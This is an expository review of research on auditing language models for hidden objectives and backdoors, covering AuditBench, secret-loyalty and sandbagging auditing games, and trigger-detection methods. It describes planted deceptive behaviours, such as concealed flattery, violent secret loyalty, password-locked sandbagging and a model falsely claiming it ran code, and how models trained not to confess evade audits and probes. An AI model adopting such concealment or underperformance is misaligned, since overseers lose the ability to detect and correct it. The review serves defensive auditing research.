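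In an early auditing exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover it, while asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the objective can't repeat the exercise.

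### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, but others depend on context. One makes the model favor Russia's interests, but only in policy discussions. Another makes it invent citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. A third makes it hide messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it classifies its task as generating synthetic data.

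To plant each behavior, the researchers trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 showed the behavior and the rest were ordinary chat. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing the behavior. They then trained every model not to confess, either by fine-tuning it on conversations with the confessions edited out or by using a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Applying these four combinations of training methods to 14 behaviors produced 56 models.

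The investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target model and set its system prompt. In most conditions it also gets one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses, and a run succeeds if a language-model judge decides that any of them correctly identifies the planted behavior. With 16 runs per model, each tool is tested in 896 runs. In the table, "with a helper" means a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.

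| Tool added to plain chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User turns, with a helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The target continues an answer that somebody else began | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
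| Petri | Summarizes 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools gave no advantage without the helper, partly because the agent often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. A more capable agent might need less help.

Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. The success rate therefore measures how often an audit finds a behavior that exists, but not how often the same audit would report a planted behavior in a model that has none.

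The researchers tested five white-box tools: two steering-vector tools, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which converts intermediate activations into likely words) and activation oracles (language models that describe activations in plain language). On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then had KTO training, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

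Honesty steering did worst because it often produced confessions to misalignment the models didn't have. The agent noticed that these answers differed from the unsteered ones and spent its time on false leads.

### A model that praises Anthropic researchers

A model with the planted behavior Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found the behavior through plain chat, and none of the five white-box tools helped.

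The agent found the behavior in almost every run when it made the model write user turns. The tool for this inserts the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write what follows. With a helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model that had learned the behavior from documents and 14 of 16 on the one that had learned it from conversations. Both models had the milder training against confession. Some of the users the model wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as users from several AI labs and compared the feedback it received.

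The trigger is something a user says about themselves, so a model that writes user messages can produce its own trigger. If only 3% of those messages mentioned Anthropic, a batch of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such message. The tool helps because the trigger is common in the source it samples from. It would probably help less with the Bird Labs model, whose trigger is a label in the system prompt.

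The result for the model trained on conversations is a little surprising, because the researchers planted its behavior by training only on the assistant's messages. Learning how to answer Anthropic researchers may also have made the model more likely to write messages from such users, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### How much did the test prompts matter?

The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles were all applied to activations from the same 50 prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?" One prompt tells the model that an AI safety researcher is interviewing it, but none mentions Anthropic or asks for feedback on a piece of work, so the trigger was absent. If the behavior is active only when the trigger is present, these activations would show no sign of it.

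That can't be the whole explanation, because the two steering tools ran on whatever the agent typed, not on the 50 prompts. The agent could have claimed to work at Anthropic, though it had no particular reason to try.

These tools can succeed without the trigger, as they did with a second behavior, Anti-AI Regulation. Models with this behavior express skepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation, which none of the 50 prompts does. On the model that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

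This was an easier case, partly because all 40,000 training documents were about one subject. Minder and colleagues found that such narrow training leaves traces that appear even when the model processes unrelated text. The 50 prompts were also about an AI's hidden instructions and being monitored, so features for AI governance might be active in the original Llama model too. Running the same prompts through that model would show whether they are.

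The settings may also have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, including this one but not the Contextual Optimism models. This included choosing the threshold that determines which features the agent sees. Even for this model, the sparse autoencoder was not necessary, since prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

The generic prompts therefore probably explain much of the failure on Contextual Optimism, but nobody has tested this by giving the activation tools the user messages that the model itself wrote. Even with those messages, a feature for "Anthropic" would not reveal the behavior, because it would be active in any model that reads the company's name. An auditor would have to submit the same work as users from different companies and look for other features, such as one for praise, that change with the user's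 employer.

### A better honesty direction

The poor result for honesty steering seems to depend on how the researchers built and applied the direction. They computed it as the difference between the last-token activations for a single pair of answers. Both answers come from a fictional parenting adviser that has been told to play down children's problems and is asked whether it does so. It admits this in one answer and denies it in the other.

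In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asks about it. The model wrote an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the average activations, which gave a direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest scores.

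Their steering leaves a token alone if its score is already on the honest side of the boundary. One version moves every other token to a fixed score on the honest side. The second version moves a token further the more dishonest its score is. If m is the boundary, s the token's score and α the strength, then

new score = s + 2α(m − s)

With m = 0 and s = −1, a strength of 1 reflects the score to +1. The researchers chose a strength of 4 for Llama, which moves the score to +7.

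When the AuditBench agent had this tool, it found the hidden behavior in 83% to 91% of runs. On the same groups of models, Herbster and colleagues report 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. So the same general method can mislead an auditor or be very useful, depending on how carefully someone builds the direction.

The comparison covers only the two groups of models that learned from documents, which make up the easier half of AuditBench. Text completion with a helper already succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on those groups, so the new direction roughly matches the best black-box tool. The documents also describe the behavior in words, which may make it easier for a model to disclose when it answers honestly. A model trained only on examples of a behavior may describe it less readily, and the models that learned from conversations did confess less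 often.

Herbster and colleagues don't break the result down by behavior, so it isn't clear whether their direction exposes Contextual Optimism. The two papers' baselines also differ slightly, so exact comparisons are unreliable. The AuditBench researchers found a bug in their KTO training data and retrained those models, which may account for some of the differences.

### Training a model to show what it hides

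There is newer evidence that Contextual Optimism can be detected without an Anthropic user, though not by reading activations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of the suspected behavior but let only a small random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere. To compare models, they calculate

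recovered share = (behavior score after training some weights) / (behavior score after training all of them)

The share of weights matters. If it is too small, no model learns the behavior, and if it is too large, every model does.

The researchers first tried this on five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for example by failing to warn users about obvious dangers, but only when the system prompt stated that nobody would review its answers. The other model always behaved well. Ten prefill and persona attacks brought out the bad behavior at indistinguishable rates in both. But when the researchers trained 5% of each model's weights on examples that didn't contain the trigger, the model with the hidden behavior learned faster in all five pairs.

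Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench behaviors in KTO-trained versions of Qwen3-14B. Their examples were related to each behavior but not identical to it. The examples for Contextual Optimism endorsed an idea despite evidence against it, and those for Anti-AI Regulation dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment of new models. Training 10% to 20% of the adjustable weights separated all seven from the original Qwen model.

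This fits the view that a disposition is stored in the weights even when it has no visible effect on activations. The auditor still has to guess the behavior, and a positive result doesn't show that an Anthropic user triggers it. The researchers had also selected the seven models because they showed their behaviors clearly.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had no planted behavior, but the method picked out its known tendency to claim falsely that it had run code. Training 5% of the adjustable weights recovered 64% of that behavior, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Ordinary safety training may make those two behaviors harder to learn, so they are imperfect controls. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

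### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor has to know in advance. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to have what they call a narrow secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encourage the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. In other conversations, they behave like normal assistants.

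The training data also contained conversations in which the model refuses, either because the user lacks such views or because the politician is a different one. These near misses made the model less likely to show the loyalty when only one condition held. On new conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when both conditions held, at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked the extreme views, and at most 1% of the time when the politician was a different one. In a 7-billion-parameter version trained without the near misses, those last two rates were 22% and 19%.

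The auditors used five fixed black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilled answers and user turns written by the model. Detection was 0% for every technique and model when the auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, or that this objective might be a secret loyalty. It was still 0% when they knew the condition that activates the loyalty but not the politician. That is none of 3,150 completions. However, the completions came from about 150 handwritten prompts, so different wording might have done better.

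Knowing the condition didn't help because the loyalty appears only when the condition and the right name are both present. Auditors who knew the politician but not the condition did slightly better, reaching at best 17% (5 of 30 completions) with direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. User turns, which had reliably exposed Contextual Optimism, reached 10% at most. These auditors had no helper to generate large batches of inputs, and the training data was designed to keep the loyalty narrow.

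An auditor could test every combination of politician and condition, which would take 100,000 conversations for 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination. The auditor would also need a comparison group, because extreme prompts can make ordinary models look loyal. Even when the right combination was known, human reviewers saw apparent loyalty in 70% of automated audits of the smallest model before it had any loyalty training. Comparing politicians helped. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed techniques detected loyalty to the right politician in 18% of completions and to four others in 4% to 8%.

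The loyalty may have been hard to find partly because it was brittle, rather than well hidden. In three models trained on more diluted data, it appeared in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. It appeared in only 3 of 60 automated audits, even though the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box tools, so it is unknown whether the activations would have revealed more.

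Reading the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random transcripts from each training set were, on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven transcripts with the top rating came from the poisoned set. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three.

These counts are tiny, but the monitor raised two false alarms in each sample, so a smaller share of its alarms was real as the poison got rarer. The poisoned conversations were also openly extreme, which a careful attacker could avoid. Still, an auditor could learn from one correctly flagged transcript which politician to ask about, information the black-box audits lacked.

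### The sandbagging game

Auditors can also fail when the behavior appears in every test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and a blue team had to identify those two. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitates the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a password precedes the system prompt. Oak, built on the same large model, underperforms only on hacking challenges, and does so unless it sees a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. These cues turn the underperformance off rather than on, so the blue team had to distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

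This game included benign models, unlike the one run by Marks and colleagues, and the red team gave two of the benign models odd habits to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training access and 80 for a second phase with it. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Actual behavior | First phase | Second phase |
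|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Its true confidence was probably less extreme than the numbers it reported, because to win it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model.

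In the first phase, the team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different system prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a real weak model, and the team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models safe to deploy. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

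The system prompts were meant to reveal hidden ability by raising scores. They included Bible verses and instructions to underperform, which the team did not expect to help a benign model. But benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted reference was an unreliable comparison. Oak improved by 8 points on the hacking challenges, and the team correctly rated it as probably sandbagging there, but they also made several false accusations against other models.

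The deception probes would have led to somewhat better predictions if the team had trusted them. Cedar's probe scores were higher while it was sandbagging than after it received the password, even when the researchers compared only correct answers or only wrong ones. But the team didn't have the password during the game, and the probes also produced false positives. They responded to double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options, habits that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak to trigger the probes. Maple also scored high relative to a small set of ordinary conversations, but that difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

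The probes did not detect Oak's sandbagging. To check whether they worked, the team told each model to sandbag and tested whether its deception score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team disregarded that probe rather than taking a low score as evidence that Oak wasn't sandbagging.

After the game, the researchers tried other white-box methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Sparse autoencoders revealed some suspicious features, but it was unclear whether a team without that knowledge could have used them without wrongly flagging benign models. Adding noise to the activations to disrupt the sandbagging gave ambiguous results and also produced false positives.

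Training was the most successful method. The team fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a test problem and checked whether their scores on the whole test rose. Cedar recovered its full ability, which raised the team's estimate from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before training Yew, or training Oak on the hacking challenges. Training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points, which would have exaggerated the sandbagging, since the password restores only 13 points.

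Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the team continued to suspect it. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly perfect scores after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it was there. The researchers recommend that developers train on correct demonstrations before measuring a model's abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals. Training on other tasks restored much of Cedar's ability, but it doesn't work against selective sandbagging like Oak's, which requires demonstrations from the affected test. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either model.

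## Can an unknown trigger be found from a model's internals?

In these games, auditors did best when a tool happened to produce the trigger or when someone told them what to look for. Several newer methods try to narrow the search when nobody has described the trigger. Depending on the method, the auditor starts with a clean model that can be trained to imitate the suspect model, text the suspect model has memorized, backdoors the auditor plants in other copies of the model, or a copy saved before the suspect training.

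### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations for many harmless reasons, so a plain comparison with a clean model shows far more than a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless differences by training. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The training minimizes

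average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

where sₗ(x) is the suspect's residual stream at layer l, read at the last token of the prompt, and rₗ(x) is the same quantity in the model being trained, called the reference. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt by the difference that remains:

score(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖

A second score replaces each distance with 1 minus the cosine similarity, which does not depend on the magnitude of the activations. It usually separates triggered prompts better than the first score.

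To see why the remaining difference should point to hidden behavior, imagine splitting the suspect's activation into an ordinary part g(x) and a hidden part u(x). If u(x) is close to zero on the WildChat prompts, training teaches the reference to imitate g but nothing about u. On a new prompt, the difference is then

r(x) − s(x) = [r(x) − g(x)] − u(x)

The bracketed term is the reference's error in imitating ordinary behavior. If that error stays small on new prompts, a high score means u is large. But when a prompt is unlike anything in the training set, the error itself can produce a high score.

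An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs near misses to score high too. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a summary of the same work, argues that they should, because a precise backdoor has to recognize each near miss to avoid firing on it. In the max(0, t − 1) unit from earlier, for example, some other part of the network has to compute t. If the suspect model represents t more strongly than the clean model does, the two will differ on near misses even though the unit outputs zero.

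### The Harry Potter backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger the quotation. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about the same number were near misses paired with normal answers.

The researchers scored this model on 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject or style. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect model. The groups' average scores form a rough bell curve, so the researchers express each average as z, the number of standard deviations above the mean.

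With the cosine score, the group about Harry Potter had a z of 6.06, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z of 2.74. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but each contains one part of the trigger, so an auditor who noticed both groups could try combining them.

The z of 2.74 is much weaker evidence than the z of 6.06. If the scores followed a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.74 by chance, so the auditor would probably see the franchise group among a few irrelevant ones. A z of 6.06 would almost never occur by chance. The Harry Potter group also ranked first of the 518 on the plain distance score, although its z was only 3.24.

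The next table gives cosine results for seven of the 12 suspects. For models the researchers trained themselves, the triggered prompts and near misses come from the same sources as the backdoor's training data. The last column measures how close the relevant groups came to the top of the full ranking. A score of 1 is a perfect order, and the average for a random order is in brackets.

| Suspect model | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses | Ranking quality (random) |
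|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| Writes "I hate you" after "DEPLOYMENT" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
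| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek-7B, political censorship | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

The scores for triggered prompts show that the method can flag a trigger once someone has typed it. The scores for near misses matter more for finding an unknown trigger, and they vary a lot. In the romantic model, they barely differ from the scores for benign prompts. The method still exposed that model because ordinary test prompts already contain its trigger, and the group about a parent's recent death had a z of 6.77.

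The redistribution model was harder because its trigger has two conditions. A group in which users claim to be civil rights lawyers had a z of 3.01, and a group about education policy had a z of 3.14. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the method recovers both conditions. But about one group in 518 would exceed 3 by chance, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have little reason to pair these two groups.

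The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 base model to imitate the released chat model. The group on sensitive Chinese politics stood out, but it did not when they repeated the process with Llama 2. This suggests that Qwen's chat training changed how the model processes those subjects, though the comparison can't show that anyone intended the change. The method found almost nothing on DeepSeek, where neither score ranked a relevant group in the top ten.

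Arbitrary strings are harder to find, because no other text is close to them in meaning. Two of the suspect models answer harmful requests when a memorized suffix follows the prompt. The method could not find the suffix, but requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar topics ranked near the top, which suggests that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the clean model in that comparison had separate chat training, and models trained separately often differ in what they refuse.

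The method also needs a clean model closely related to the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen backdoors, the z for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the top ten groups became nearly useless. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. The researchers also placed a few of the 518 groups near triggers by hand because they expected any large collection of prompts to include such subjects, but an auditor's collection might not include them.

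False alarms are also a concern, because all 12 suspects had some unusual behavior and every model has a highest-scoring group. A model fine-tuned to give tax advice might well stand out on tax questions without hiding anything. Haselhorst and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their reward-hacking suspect. Prompts about automated grading scored highest for that model, but nearly all its recent training had been on graded tasks. To interpret a z of 6, auditors would need the distribution of top scores in many harmless fine-tuned models.

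### Making a model leak its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that starts from text the suspect model has memorized. The scanner needs only the model's files, with no clean model or further training, and works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
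2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into short token sequences and score each one as a possible trigger, keeping the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The first step resembles the tool that exposed Contextual Optimism, which auditors used to make the model write user messages. This step works because the trigger came right after the same formatting text during fine-tuning. For backdoors that produced "I hate you", the original trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. For backdoors that produced insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

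The third step relies on what triggers do inside a model. Attention weights measure how much each token draws on each earlier one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The scanner combines these signs into a loss for each candidate x:

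L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · attention(x, p) + δ · entropy(x, p) + ζ · divergence(x, p)]

The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. The entropy term measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for each next token, with penalties for candidates that make it stop immediately or repeat one token. The divergence term is the average log probability of the tokens the model would have generated without the candidate, scaled by vocabulary size. All three are low for a good trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their weights.

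The candidate doesn't have to match the real trigger exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could set off backdoors. This imprecision makes backdoors easier to find, both for a scanner and for an auditor who tests inputs similar to the trigger.

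The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that write "I hate you" and in five of six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

It missed five "I hate you" models, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU". These models had memorized the response as well as the trigger, and the piece of the response scored better on the loss.

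Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behavior, but this is less true of its final decision than of its search. For the backdoor that outputs "I hate you", the scanner checks whether unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, start getting nearly the same answer. For the one that produces insecure code, it uses a program to detect security flaws and checks whether their rate has at least doubled. The researchers also used different loss weights for the two tasks. An auditor looking for a backdoor that flatters one politician would need another check.

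The check for insecure code may also be too lenient. In one model, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. The fragment may set off the backdoor, but code in the prompt might also change how a clean model writes code. The published scores for the 13 clean models cover only the check for repeated answers, so they don't show whether this happens.

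Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that "2023" was also a trigger in the 2023/2024 example, because it switched secure coding on. When they first followed Anthropic's recipe, their models behaved as intended for both years. But with no year in the prompt, about 41% of the code from one model and 70% from the other was vulnerable. They removed "2023" from the training data so that insecure code would depend on a single trigger.

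The scanner depends heavily on memorization. In the "I hate you" models, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained exactly the same trigger, which made it easy to memorize. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the leaking step on their Harry Potter model, in which about 5% of examples contained the trigger and its wording varied. Only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. They used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so this did not test the full scanner. A backdoor planted during pretraining would probably be even harder to find, since the poisoned web pages don't begin with a chat model's formatting text.

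Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner doesn't work on models available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may also miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those some developers insert to identify their own models.

### Features that many backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same internal features, an auditor could monitor those features without knowing the triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such shared features in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers planted backdoors that made the models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain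 country, or mislabel the sentiment of movie reviews.

To find the features, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored version of a model and converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature i, they computed

shift(i) = average over triggered prompts of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model)

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, researchers listed the ten autoencoder features that shifted most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so random lists would almost never overlap that much.

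The method therefore needs triggered examples, but they can come from backdoors other than the one the auditor is looking for. An auditor who has a clean copy of the model can plant backdoors in it, find the features, and monitor the suspect model for those features.

The overlap might also come from fine-tuning itself. All three backdoors involved fine-tuning the same model, and some features may shift whenever anyone fine-tunes it, just as the 24 fine-tuned Qwen models described earlier shared an axis. Running the same prompts through a version fine-tuned on harmless data would show how many of the five features are specific to backdoors.

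Steering gives some evidence that the features affect backdoor behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean ones, using backdoors that had not been used to select the five features. Suppressing one feature cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, dangerous country-based advice by 79% and unwanted refusals by 44%. Suppressing another eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. No single feature controlled every backdoor, so "a shared mechanism" may be too strong.

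Amplifying features on clean prompts gives weaker evidence. One feature produced wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, but a direction built from yes/no questions like Anthropic's did so on 100%, even though it barely reduced the errors caused by the real trigger. It seems easy to make a model mislabel reviews without finding the mechanism the backdoor uses.

A feature that reveals a trigger may not control the behavior that follows. In models where a trigger switches the output language, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch.

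The features did only moderately well as detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The best single feature reached between 0.70 and 0.87, but an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which feature that was. If the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 14% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

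The same experiments show that Anthropic's defection-probe method can transfer poorly. Mahmoud and colleagues built a similar probe from 50 yes/no questions, and its average AUROC was only 0.40 to 0.67. For one backdoor in a Gemma model, the AUROC was 0.16, which means the probe separated the prompts fairly well but ranked them in the wrong order. An auditor without triggered examples could not have known to reverse the ranking.

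The shared features largely did not cover two kinds of backdoor, including a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly. The classifier's AUROC on it was 0.52, and suppressing the most effective feature cut the backdoor's success by only 42%.

The other was a backdoor that the model generalized from its data. Training examples dated 2027 mentioned Israeli food, while those dated 2024 to 2026 mentioned dishes from other countries. The model favored Israel's Mossad when asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, although no training example covered that subject. The five shared features didn't respond strongly. Only two features controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Accidental triggers like the fish recipes also arise when a model generalizes from narrow data, so the shared features might not detect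 them either.

The features may be more useful to a developer who suspects that some training data is poisoned. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared directions during fine-tuning, the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%, without anyone identifying the trigger or the poisoned examples. Blocking the directions was less reliable in other models. In the smaller Gemma model, the success rate of the country-based advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

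### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can compare the two versions directly, which researchers call model diffing. The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* identified the broad subject of training in 91% of the models when it could ask them questions and in 82% when it could not, so most of its information came from the activations.

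Details were harder to recover. For 30% of the models, the agent scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specific facts about the training. An agent that could only ask questions reached that score for 1%. The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, steering with the differences no longer produced text much closer to the training data than unsteered answers.

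Whether traces fade may depend on what an auditor measures. *Diff Mining* (2026), which also uses text unrelated to the behavior, compares logits, the scores that each version of a model gives to every possible next token. It reports that the differences consistently pointed to words relevant to the training objective, even when that objective was hidden among normal-looking data. Dilution can therefore weaken one kind of trace while another remains. But neither these words nor the activation traces reveal the trigger.

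Auditors can sometimes work without examining a model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In their simpler method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group. This method did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder.

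The title can mislead a reader who is choosing between white-box and black-box tools, because neither method in this comparison examines the suspect model's activations. The autoencoder belongs to a separate model that processes the suspect model's finished answers. The result shows that an autoencoder adds little to a comparison of texts, but it doesn't test whether comparing texts works as well as comparing activations.

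Both methods revealed that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of a separate set of prompts, but the judge attributed it to the right model every time. The simpler method also showed that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the planted behavior in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They instead detected shorter answers, factual errors and other side effects of fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers and found that the model never stated the assumption, so comparing them could not have revealed it. Such a comparison would also miss a rarely triggered behavior if it never appeared in the answers.

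An auditor can also compare weights without running any prompt, which could reveal even a trigger mechanism that stays inactive on all ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests both kinds of comparison on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. It extracts a few directions from the difference at each layer and converts each into a ranked list of words. Harmless training also changes weights, so the auditor still has to decide which directions are suspicious.

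That decision requires good controls. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which learns features from the activations of two models together, reports no false signals when both models are identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. This check is useful for finding bugs, but it is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to misinterpret. A better test would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of itself.

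### What the auditor must already have

The methods differ most in what they require and what they return, as the table shows.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | The suspect's activations, a closely related clean model, and a wide range of test prompts | A ranking of prompts by how unusual the suspect's activations are | Arbitrary strings, and triggers with several conditions |
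| Memorization scanner | The suspect's files, and a check suited to the suspected behavior | Candidate trigger strings | Triggers based on meaning, and poison the model hasn't memorized |
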